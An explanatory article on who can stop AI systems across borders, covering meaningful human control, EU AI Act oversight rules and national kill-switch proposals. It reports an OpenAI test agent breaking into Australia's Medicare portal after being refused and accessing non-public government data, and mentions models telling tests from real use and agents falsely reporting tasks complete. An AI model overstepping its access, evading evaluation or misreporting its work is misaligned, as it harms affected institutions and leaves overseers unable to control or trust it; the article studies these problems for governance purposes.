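# Human control of AI across borders, and the case for built-in brakes

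## Who can stop an AI system, and where the question comes from

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of people to direct what an AI system does, and to correct or halt it when it does something they do not want. For a program on one's own computer, this mostly means closing the window. Modern AI systems are harder to control because a company in one country builds the system, a data centre in another runs it, and its effects appear on websites, in bank accounts and in machines wherever its users are. Companies and governments share the power to stop it, but each has authority over only part of this chain. Much of the present debate is therefore about brakes, meaning any mechanism that holds, slows or stops an AI system until a person with authority decides what happens next. The debate takes much of its language, and some of its confusions, from an older argument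 about weapons.

### What there is to stop

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes general-purpose AI as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, from writing text to operating a computer. The software learns through a network of simple processing units joined by connections. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of those connections when the model makes mistakes. Each strength is a number called a weight, and the weights together make up the trained model. Because the weights can be stored in computer files, anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

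A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Building one takes compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. The same experts estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, which helps explain why so few companies do it.

Who can stop an AI system depends largely on whether its developer publishes the weights. A hosted model runs on the machines of the developer or its cloud provider, and users send it requests over the internet, so the host can always refuse further requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and copies run wherever people download them. This helps researchers and users with little money. But nobody can recall published weights, the safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run the model without monitoring.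 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. If that gap holds, in about a year open-weight models will be able to do much of what hosted frontier models can do today, and no developer will be able to switch them off.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as code, websites and payments. A person can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may already have acted on its own mistake, for example by sending an email. According to Casper and colleagues, developers released agents at a sharply rising rate in 2025 and gave them more autonomy.

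### One request, three countries

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper in Nairobi uses an agent to pay her firm's suppliers. The firm bought the agent from a software company, which built it on a hosted frontier model. The model's developer is in San Francisco, and the model runs in a cloud provider's data centres near Dublin. The bookkeeper tells the agent to pay every invoice due this week. Her instruction goes to Dublin, where the model works out the steps, and the agent carries them out in the firm's accounting software, email and bank account.

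The bookkeeper can decline to confirm a payment or close the session, which halts that task but does not bring back money already sent. Her employer can withdraw the agent's passwords and payment rights, which stops it only in that firm. The bank can refuse a transfer, perhaps without knowing that an AI system asked for it. The software company can switch off the agent for all its customers. Kenyan authorities can, if the law allows it, order the firm to stop using the service or order network operators to block it, but the agent would still work for a user in Lagos.

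In Dublin, the cloud provider can shut down the servers or close the developer's account, and a court or regulator with the right powers can order it to. If the developer also rents capacity elsewhere, the requests may go there instead.

The developer in San Francisco has the broadest control. It can suspend one customer, block a whole class of requests, or withdraw the model from everyone in every region at once. The developer is under American jurisdiction. The bookkeeper has no control over its decision, and her government has little unless its law applies abroad.

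Now suppose the software company had run an open-weight model on its own machines. Neither the developer nor the cloud provider could switch it off. Only whoever runs the copy, and the people and institutions around them, could stop it.

Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a review of industry practice. Developers, cloud platforms, open-source projects and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) each have primary responsibility for different controls, and "no single actor controls the full stack". When one agent hands parts of a job to others, Casper and colleagues think whoever operates the coordinating software should oversee the whole chain. In the Nairobi case, that operator is probably the software company, which owns neither the model nor the bank account.

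### In, on and out of the loop

It also matters when the person with the switch comes into the decision. The usual terms for this appear in *Losing Humanity* (2012), a study of robotic weapons by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out.

A system with a human in the loop acts only on a person's command. One example is the Reaper, an armed drone. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) reproduces a statement in which the British government told parliament that every use of the Reaper's weapons depended on commands from the flight crew.

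With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that worked in a web browser, had a "watch mode" of this kind, which required the user to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email.

With a human out of the loop, the system selects and acts without any human input. The Harpy, a loitering munition (a weapon that flies over a wide area in search of a target), comes close to this. People decide to launch it, but according to the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), it needs no human approval of the particular target it attacks.

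The boundaries between these labels vary by source. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a person on the loop, if the supervision was too limited to make a difference. The American military's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons used the term "autonomous weapon system" more broadly, to include weapons under human supervision, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out. In civilian guidance, the European ethics guidelines summarised in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* keep the first two positions and add a "human in command", who supervises at a high level.

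An agent can also move between positions within a single job. Besides its watch mode, Operator asked for the user's confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and declined some high-risk tasks. Between those points, it clicked through pages without anyone approving each step. "Human in the loop" therefore describes such a system accurately only some of the time.

### A phrase from the weapons debate

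A person can be in the loop and still understand nothing about what they are approving. The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of a dispute over this problem. In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems "will always be under human control". Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on harm from weapons, compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. In the note, the ministry's planners had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without asking a human, would be only a small technical step. They thought this would be legal as long as the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

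If both documents were accepted, "human control" could mean almost anything. Every weapon has a human who sets the limits of its mission, and Article 36 argued that this alone was clearly not enough. Its April 2013 paper asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. The operator would need adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a person would have to start the attack through a positive action, and those responsible would have to answer for the outcome.

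The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a ban, launched in the same month. In May Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, called for national moratoria, and in November 117 states agreed to hold a meeting of experts on such weapons the next year, according to the chronology in Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. Delegates in Geneva that November received Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), which raised the question of when human control over a weapon stops being meaningful. At the experts' meeting in May 2014, many states welcomed the phrase "meaningful human control" as a basis for discussion, but others wanted more work on it first.

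*Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why meaningful human control caught on when the proposal for a ban did not. The concept left room for some autonomy in weapons, people without technical training could understand it, and it let governments avoid the old dispute over what "autonomy" means. Its vagueness was part of its appeal. UNIDIR acknowledged this in 2014, describing the concept as an approach to the discussion, not a solution to the technical and legal problems.

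Researchers soon applied the phrase outside the military. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, list work on automated vehicles, surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and the moderation of social media. These fields share a problem with weapons, the "responsibility gap", in which a system does harm and no person can properly be blamed. The same researchers record the complaint that the concept is ill-defined and gives designers little guidance. For Casper and colleagues (2026), how to put meaningful human control into practice as agents gain autonomy is still an open problem.

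Article 36 wrote of meaningful human control over individual attacks, but, as UNIDIR observed, the phrase came into use without the words "over individual attacks". Some speakers then meant control over a single attack, others control over the weapon, and others control over functions such as selecting a target. Discussions of human control over civilian AI also leave unspecified what people should control, and different brakes control different things.

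### Four places for a brake

The most familiar brake is human approval of a single action. The agent in Nairobi stops before it sends the money and waits for the bookkeeper to approve or refuse. Nobody proposes requiring approval for every click. Singapore's official framework for agents, as Casper and colleagues summarise it, calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes decisions and irreversible actions.

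Before any user sees a model, its developer can pause training or hold back the release until someone has judged the evidence on what the model can do. This is an evaluation point, a brake set in advance at a fixed stage. Requiring approval for a single action is a smaller brake of the same kind. A manager at the developer usually decides, sometimes with a regulator observing. The decision is only as good as the evidence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that tests before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use.

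Once a system is running, the brake is emergency shutdown, often called a kill switch. This covers anything from cutting off some users to switching off the system entirely, and somebody has to notice the problem in time to use it. With a hosted model, it is at least clear who could shut it down, but stopping an open-weight model would require everyone running a copy to switch it off.

The last place for a brake is the hardware. Frontier training needs so many specialised chips that limits in the chips or the data centres might constrain a developer who ignores every other brake. This appeals to anyone worried about published weights or uncooperative companies, because someone who copies the weights still needs the machines to run them.

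The maker can build any of these brakes into the system, the hosting service or the hardware, so that it works without a new decision by each user or government. This is useful across borders because a confirmation prompt that a developer writes in San Francisco also appears in Nairobi, without a treaty. But built-in brakes also largely leave the maker to choose where to brake and for whom.

### The dispute over brakes

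Supporters hold that brakes are the minimum condition of safe use. If nobody can interrupt a system, an error runs until it has finished, and there may be no one to answer for it. Human Rights Watch made the argument about accountability for weapons in 2012. It considered whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot itself could bear the blame, and found each option unsatisfactory. The general principle now has wide backing. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies and government institutes, took part in the work compiled by Casper and colleagues in 2026, which lists interruptibility and human oversight among its ten principles for managing agents. But it is easy to agree on a principle, and the same document reports that governance lags behind the autonomy companies are already granting.

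Critics who call brakes unworkable can also quote that document, which concedes that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them. It also reports approval fatigue, in which users get used to the prompts and click yes without looking. Two AI companies, Anthropic and Perplexity, have both described this as a core vulnerability. The European Union's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) is harsher. It argues that adding a person to an automated decision does not in itself improve outcomes, and can shift blame onto an operator who never had real power over the result. This is strong evidence against asking a weary employee to review a thousand prompts, but it has much less bearing on the decision to release a model, which a company makes rarely and can take weeks over.

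A different worry is that controls can be evaded. Users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, and models are becoming harder to test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found it increasingly common for models to distinguish a test from real use, which means an evaluation could miss a dangerous capability. By July 2026 Casper and colleagues were describing behaviour that undermines control as a major practical challenge to safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. That term covers any situation in which a system acts outside the limits set for it and the people responsible cannot promptly correct or stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for a graver case, in which no one has control and there is no clear way to regain it.

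Another objection is that a company that pauses while its rivals continue may lose customers, and a country that imposes brakes alone may lose the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this some support, describing a pace of development that can push firms to put speed ahead of managing risk. It also notes that governments that act too early may impose useless or even harmful rules, while those that wait for firm evidence leave people exposed. Casper and colleagues answer part of this objection by arguing that doubts about reliability and security are already holding back the adoption of agents, so safety work can help a product sell. That seems right for a payment agent that customers do not yet trust, but it does not show that a developer who delays a frontier model for three months can catch up.

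Abbink and colleagues warn against overrating human control, since machines can be faster and more accurate than people and are free of some human failings. A self-driving car, for example, does not get drunk. That is a good argument for replacing some drivers with software, but it leaves open who should be able to take the cars off the road when the software is faulty.

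## What makes human control meaningful

Article 36 listed what the operator of a weapon would need, but offered no general theory of control that an engineer could apply to a car or a hiring program. Two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They began with people who seem to be in control but are not. One operator presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Another can influence the machine, but does not know what it can do or cannot react properly in the circumstances. Blaming either of them for the result could be unfair, and it would be hard to do in court because criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity.

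### Tracking and tracing

The theory adapts an idea from the philosophy of free will called guidance control. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) summarises this as the view that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Responsibility does not require the power to escape cause and effect. Handing a decision to a machine therefore does not by itself remove human responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions that any such machine must meet.

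Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature and not with the humidity. The test for tracking is whether the system would have behaved differently if the reason had been different.

Tracing means one can follow the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person needs a proper technical understanding of the system and moral understanding of its effects. Someone supervising an automated vehicle without knowing the traffic rules would not qualify.

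A system could meet both conditions while running unattended for hours, and having an operator at the controls does not guarantee that it meets either.

The hard part of tracking is deciding which reasons count. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that the system must respond to the considerations that really count for or against an action, whether or not they move the people in charge. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why this matters. Between 2016 and 2019 it compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had declared, and often issued debt notices where the two differed. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), management put the volume of notices ahead of their accuracy. The scheme responded very well to what its managers wanted, but badly to whether people owed the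 money.

### Four properties for designers

An engineer cannot tell what to build from two abstract conditions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to turn them into four properties, which they illustrate with automated cars and software that scores job candidates' video interviews.

The system should have an explicit domain of use, with moral limits as well as technical ones. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive, and outside those conditions the human driver is responsible. Moral limits are needed too, because a tool can do things it should not be used for. Common sense is enough to rule out using a hammer as a weapon, but designers of hiring software cannot rely on it. They would have to write the limits down, accounting for both the employer's aim of reducing discrimination and the applicants' interest in how they present themselves.

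People and machines also need compatible representations of the task and of each other. If the driver thinks the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control, nobody is controlling the car.

The third property is a rule of proportion. A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

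A hiring manager with the final say over every candidate still lacks the ability to exercise that authority if she merely signs off on the software's list.

Finally, designers should link each action of the system to decisions by people who know, when they decide, that they will have to answer for the result. An investigator should later be able to find the decisions behind any harm, which requires records of choices about design, policy and use. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that this property may demand more than the original tracing condition. They arrived at the four properties by structured brainstorming among specialists from several fields, and no trial has shown that a system with all four is safer.

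### Agents, and deciding in advance

Unlike a hiring decision, an agent's work often has no clear moment at which a person can step in. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) imagines the head of a research group whose agent handles her correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving every message saves her little work, but if she only looks at overall patterns, she may act too late. Over a week, the agent declines many meetings, each time for a good reason. But it mostly turns away students who need supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice, and she would never have accepted that pattern.

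The agent responded to immediate reasons, such as a full calendar, but not to her broader commitment to her students. Baum and colleagues take this distinction from earlier work on self-driving cars. A car can brake and merge perfectly and still not follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

One proposal is to do much of the human work before the agent starts. The person in charge writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the purposes of the job, what the agent may and may not do, the commitments it must weigh when the rules don't cover a situation, and the conditions under which it must hand control back to a human. While the agent works, she steps in only if one of those conditions is met, for example when the agent's uncertainty passes a set threshold. Afterwards she compares what the agent did with the agenda and revises the agenda.

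This also changes what she is responsible for. On this account, she must answer for harm within the scope of her role even if she did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen it, because she had the chance to take precautions. Answering for harm means explaining and justifying her conduct. She is then to blame only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse.

The proposal is a philosophical argument, and it depends on software that can hold such an agenda, keep records that people can check against it, and adopt revisions promptly. Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents can do this, citing a study in which agents reported tasks as complete when they were not. If the software falls short, they say, people should postpone high-risk uses until it improves. They also admit that agendas and inspection records can end up being only for show.

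### Control and oversight

Baum and colleagues call all of this oversight. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, think regulators use the word for too many things. They reserve "control" for operational measures meant to prevent a failure before or while the system runs, such as a programmed limit or a person whose approval the system needs. "Oversight" is either a job for management and governance or a review after the event. It detects failures, corrects them or gives an organisation a reason to avoid the next one. A bank exercises oversight when it reviews a fraudulent payment the next day and reverses it, but if it cannot get the money back, the review produces only a report.

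Oversight can prevent harm only when it sets off a control. An alarm is of little use unless somebody can act on it.

Control needs either limits fixed in advance or a person who can judge quickly enough. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for a person to supervise, but engineers understand it well enough to define its limits. Software that rewrites code in a complex system is harder to control. Automated tests can check the changes, but Manheim and Homewood see no meaningful way for a person to supervise them in real time, since even the system's developers often do not understand the effects of the changes.

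The boundary between oversight and control is less firm than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood describe a production line with a human inspector at the end, and they leave it to management whether to treat this as a machine under oversight or as a single system with a built-in control. In practice, what matters is whether anyone can stop the harm before it happens.

Laws that blur oversight and control overstate the protection they provide, because the public expects "oversight" to mean prevention, while a company may provide only someone who reads the logs. Manheim and Homewood criticize the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, for assuming that oversight works. The Act offers no evidence for this assumption and leaves standards bodies to work out what oversight requires.

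### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 is the Act's main rule on human oversight. It covers "high-risk" systems, including those for listed uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and some built into products.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, this is a requirement for control, though the Act calls it oversight. Under paragraph 3, the measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The Act therefore allows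 built-in brakes but does not always require them.

Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
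- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

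Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article specifies how much time they must have. The duty to remain aware of automation bias also offers limited protection, because a person can know about the bias and still give in to it.

Baum and colleagues argue that their advance agenda is compatible with Article 14. No court has tested this, because the article does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a package of amendments postponing the high-risk rules took effect six days before that date. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products, according to *New application dates high risk AI system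 rules*, a notice from Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation.

### Five questions

The EDPS, drawing on earlier research, lists four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, real freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. It separately asks organisations to allow enough time for review and warns against assuming that operators know what to do. Combined with the rule of proportion and with Articles 14 and 26, this yields a short test for any named person and any particular decision:

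1. Does the person have the authority to say no?
2. Do they have the information to judge?
3. Do they have the time?
4. Do they have the competence?
5. Do they have a stop that works?

A single "no" fails the test, because more of one thing does not make up for the lack of another. An expert with only four seconds per case, for example, has the knowledge but not the time to be in control. The test leaves out intentions, which outsiders can rarely verify, but they can see targets and penalties. An employee who will be penalized for overriding the machine does not have the authority to do so, even if her job description says she does.

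A benefits officer who sees a risk score beside each claim formally makes the decision. Advisers in Polish employment offices were in a similar position from 2014 to 2019, when an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. The advisers could override it. But the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Advisers who faced all of these conditions failed every question. A benefits officer with a manageable caseload, reasons for each score and a manager who accepts overrides could pass, at least for single claims. She still could not stop a faulty system from scoring everyone else, so somebody above her needs to be able to stop the whole system.

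Suppose an engineer supervises 300 agents that each take 24 actions an hour, for a total of 7,200 an hour, or two every second. She may have the authority, the competence and a command that halts them all, but she has no time to judge each action. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take 60 engineers. She can still control the agents' permissions, the rules they work under and the conditions that make them stop and ask. She might pass the test for those decisions if the records are reliable and the agents actually stop. If the agents also negotiate with one another, her case falls outside what Baum and colleagues claim to cover.

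The third case is the bookkeeper in Nairobi, who uses a hosted model from abroad. If the agent shows her the invoice and the account number and waits, she can pass all five questions for that payment, but she fails most of them for the model itself. She has no say in how the developer changes it, little information about what has changed and no way to stop it outside her own session. The developer's staff in San Francisco can stop it everywhere, but they know nothing about her suppliers. Whether a human is in control therefore depends on which decision one means.

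### Vagueness and scapegoats

Researchers find the concept ill-defined, and Liu and Xu report that the United States has also criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. This is a fair objection to any law that simply requires control to be "meaningful", because no inspector can measure whether a system tracks the relevant reasons.

An inspector can, however, ask for caseloads, count overrides, read the guidance given to staff and press the stop button. Courts have also long enforced standards such as reasonable care without a formula. Manheim and Homewood even suggest a rough measure, the product of coverage, detection and remediation. If reviewers look at half of all decisions, notice 60% of the errors in them and correct 80% of those, they fix 24% of all errors (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8). Even with a sharper definition of control, somebody would still have to decide whether 24% is enough, based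 on how much risk is acceptable.

The objection about scapegoats is more serious. Tracing requires at least one person with the right understanding, and a company could try to satisfy it by training an employee, naming her as responsible and giving her no power. Even when the person has power, it may be a mistake to hold only that person responsible. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. The accident is easy to trace to her, but American crash investigators also found, according to the EDPS, that Uber's design did not adequately ensure that the driver was supervising the car. Tracing should therefore be combined with the rule of proportion, so that whoever designs a job that people predictably cannot do bears part of the responsibility.

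Baum and colleagues seem to make this problem worse by holding people answerable even when they are not at fault. They reply that owing an explanation is different from deserving blame, and that one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's, so a provider whose software ignored the agenda is fully answerable too. This reply works as philosophy, but in an ordinary workplace, the employee who has to explain may lose her job before anyone has questioned the provider.

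A long chain of companies can also produce the opposite result, where nobody meets the tracing condition, which requires one person to have both a technical and a moral understanding of the system. In the Nairobi case, the developer's engineers understand the model and the bookkeeper understands the payments, but perhaps nobody understands both. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, such a system is not under meaningful human control, even if many people are watching it.

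## Why one country's control stops at its border

A bookkeeper in Nairobi cannot stop the model behind her AI agent, and neither can her government, because the servers are in Ireland and the developer is in California. A state's power over an AI system depends on whether the law gives it jurisdiction over the company or the conduct, and on whether it can reach anyone to fine or anything to seize or switch off.

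### Making a law and enforcing it

International law recognises several grounds on which a state may make rules. The least disputed is territory. Ireland can regulate a data centre near Dublin because it is on Irish territory, whoever owns the computers inside. A state may also regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies registered under its law, so the United States can give a San Francisco developer orders about servers it rents in Dublin. A more contested ground is effects, where a state applies its law to foreign conduct that causes substantial harm at home. Competition authorities have long used it against foreign price-fixing cartels. Applied to AI, it could produce many overlapping claims, since a popular hosted model has effects in nearly every country and a hundred governments could claim authority over its developer.

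Lawyers call it extraterritorial reach when a state applies its law to people or conduct outside its territory. Enforcing such a law is much harder than passing it. The classic case is from 1927, when the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled on a collision at sea between a French steamer, the *Lotus*, and a Turkish ship. Eight Turkish nationals had died, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. The court allowed this, partly because the deaths had occurred on a Turkish vessel, but held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Turkey was able to try the officer because the *Lotus* had sailed on to Constantinople and he had gone ashore. If he had gone home to France, Turkish police could not have arrested him there without France's permission.

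An AI developer can offer its system in a country without having any presence there. The state can fine a foreign company, but it can collect the money only if the company has assets within its borders or a foreign court helps, and courts are generally reluctant to enforce another state's penalties. A developer with a local office and many paying customers in the country will often comply to avoid losing them, but one with neither can ignore the fine.

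Some laws apply only to companies based in the country that makes them. The House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, voted by 203 to 148 to make it a crime to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or gives advice on it. De Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots* that the Home Office minister objected that the offences would apply only to companies based in the UK. Several of the chatbots that prompted the vote, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, come from American companies.

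### Five routes across a border

AI crosses borders by several routes, and a state that can act on one may be helpless on another.

When a foreign developer serves local users, the users' state can ban the model, block it or stop local firms from paying for it. People can get around a block by sending their traffic through another country. The state can also impose conditions on local customers. A clause that the British government proposed in October 2026 seems to work this way. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece critical of the clause, says that a developer anywhere in the world could count as a "critical supplier" if a British energy company or data centre used its model. None of these measures lets the users' state change the model or withdraw it elsewhere, though the developer's home state can order both.

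If the computing happens abroad, only the state hosting the machines can send in inspectors or cut the power. But even that state has limited control. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, written by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, gives the example of a European firm that moves its AI work to a data centre in Frankfurt. The firm's application may still call a model hosted in another country and depend on login and monitoring services run from several more. Germany could close the data centre, but it could not run the service without the foreign parts.

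A state can do very little to control a model once its weights are published. The developer's home state can try to prevent publication. Afterwards, any state can punish people who run a copy on its territory, but they can be hard to find because running a copy on a private machine requires no account with anyone. The British clause, as Smith describes it, could also cover developers of open-weight models, though they could do little more than hand over test results.

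An AI agent that acts on systems in another country may have no user, customer or contract there, and that country may then have nobody to forbid or fine. The affected country can claim jurisdiction because the agent's effects occur there, and it can secure or unplug its own computers. But the agent keeps running until someone stops it or cuts off its access in the country where it runs.

Development can also move to a country with looser rules. The country it leaves loses its territorial control over the staff and data centres, though it may keep some authority over its own citizens and over sales to its own market. Moving a frontier developer is expensive because the new country needs enough chips, electricity and engineers. It costs less for a company that dislikes a rule to release its model late or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that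 developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. She blames regulation, although the percentages alone do not show how many of the delays it caused.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an agent belonging to OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI was testing the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of a public one, on a research question about medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released to parliament on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed.

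The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time, it turned to the Medicare statistics portal, which researchers use for aggregated figures. (Other accounts give 18 June, which was still the date in San Francisco.) After the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The company told Information Age that the information obtained included aggregate health statistics and internal file names (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

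Nobody in Australia noticed, and neither did OpenAI at the time. The company found the Medicare break-in only when it searched billions of past agent runs, a review it began after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented it by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public.

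Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. Its testers confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the agency took the portal offline at 6 p.m. that day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public later that month.

By 6 October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. That day its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had treated the matter as technical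 and looked for technical contacts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

The email came 83 days after the break-in. For the first 54 days, OpenAI may not have known about the break-in either, and an American agency with the same portal would probably have been just as unaware, so the border cannot explain that part of the delay. For the remaining 29 days, OpenAI knew but Australia did not. Australia closed the portal less than six days after the email arrived, even though the email went unread for a day and a half.

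The decision that mattered most was whether the agent should go on after the portal had refused it. We can put the five questions from the previous section to the Australian government about that decision.

- Authority: it had none over a test run by an American company. It could at most apply its law afterwards, and at the time of the hearing it was still considering whether the hack had broken Australian law. OpenAI says that it did not intend what its models did, which could complicate any offence that requires intention.
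- Information: it had none until 10 September.
- Time: it had none, because the break-in was long over.
- Competence: it largely had this. The agency's own testers confirmed the flaw, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, could help.
- A stop that works: it had one for the portal and none for the agent.

Australia therefore failed four of the five. For the smaller decision to take the portal offline, it passed all five as soon as someone told it about the problem. The government is considering a duty to report incidents quickly, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Such a duty would have provided the missing information up to 29 days sooner, but it would not have stopped the agent, and it depends on the company noticing what its own agents have done.

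### The British kill switch

In May 2026 Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones and the independent Baroness Kidron proposed a similar amendment, which was on the list of amendments to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) as of 21 August.

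Their amendment would let a minister order a shutdown if the minister has reasonable grounds to believe that important computer systems have been compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result is a "catastrophic risk", such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life. The minister would then have to report to parliament within seven days. Data centres and AI providers would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. Failing to do so would be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. A company could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation if the government stepped in to enforce them.

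The power covers AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK, and the definition doesn't require the provider to be based there. Ministers could enforce it by closing premises and turning off systems, but this is only practical inside the UK.

The government rejected the idea on 11 September. In a statement quoted in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), its spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson said companies were responsible for making their products safe, and cited model testing by the government's AI Security Institute and the protection the bill already gave essential services. Officials added that the government was considering more targeted measures.

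Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee known for his warnings about AI, had some sympathy for the decision. According to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), he thinks one state's switch would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of the providers and the whole infrastructure behind them. The ThoughtSpot executive objected that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, and that shutting them all down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent. He would rather have them know which passwords and network paths each agent can use, so that they can cut off one system and leave the rest running.

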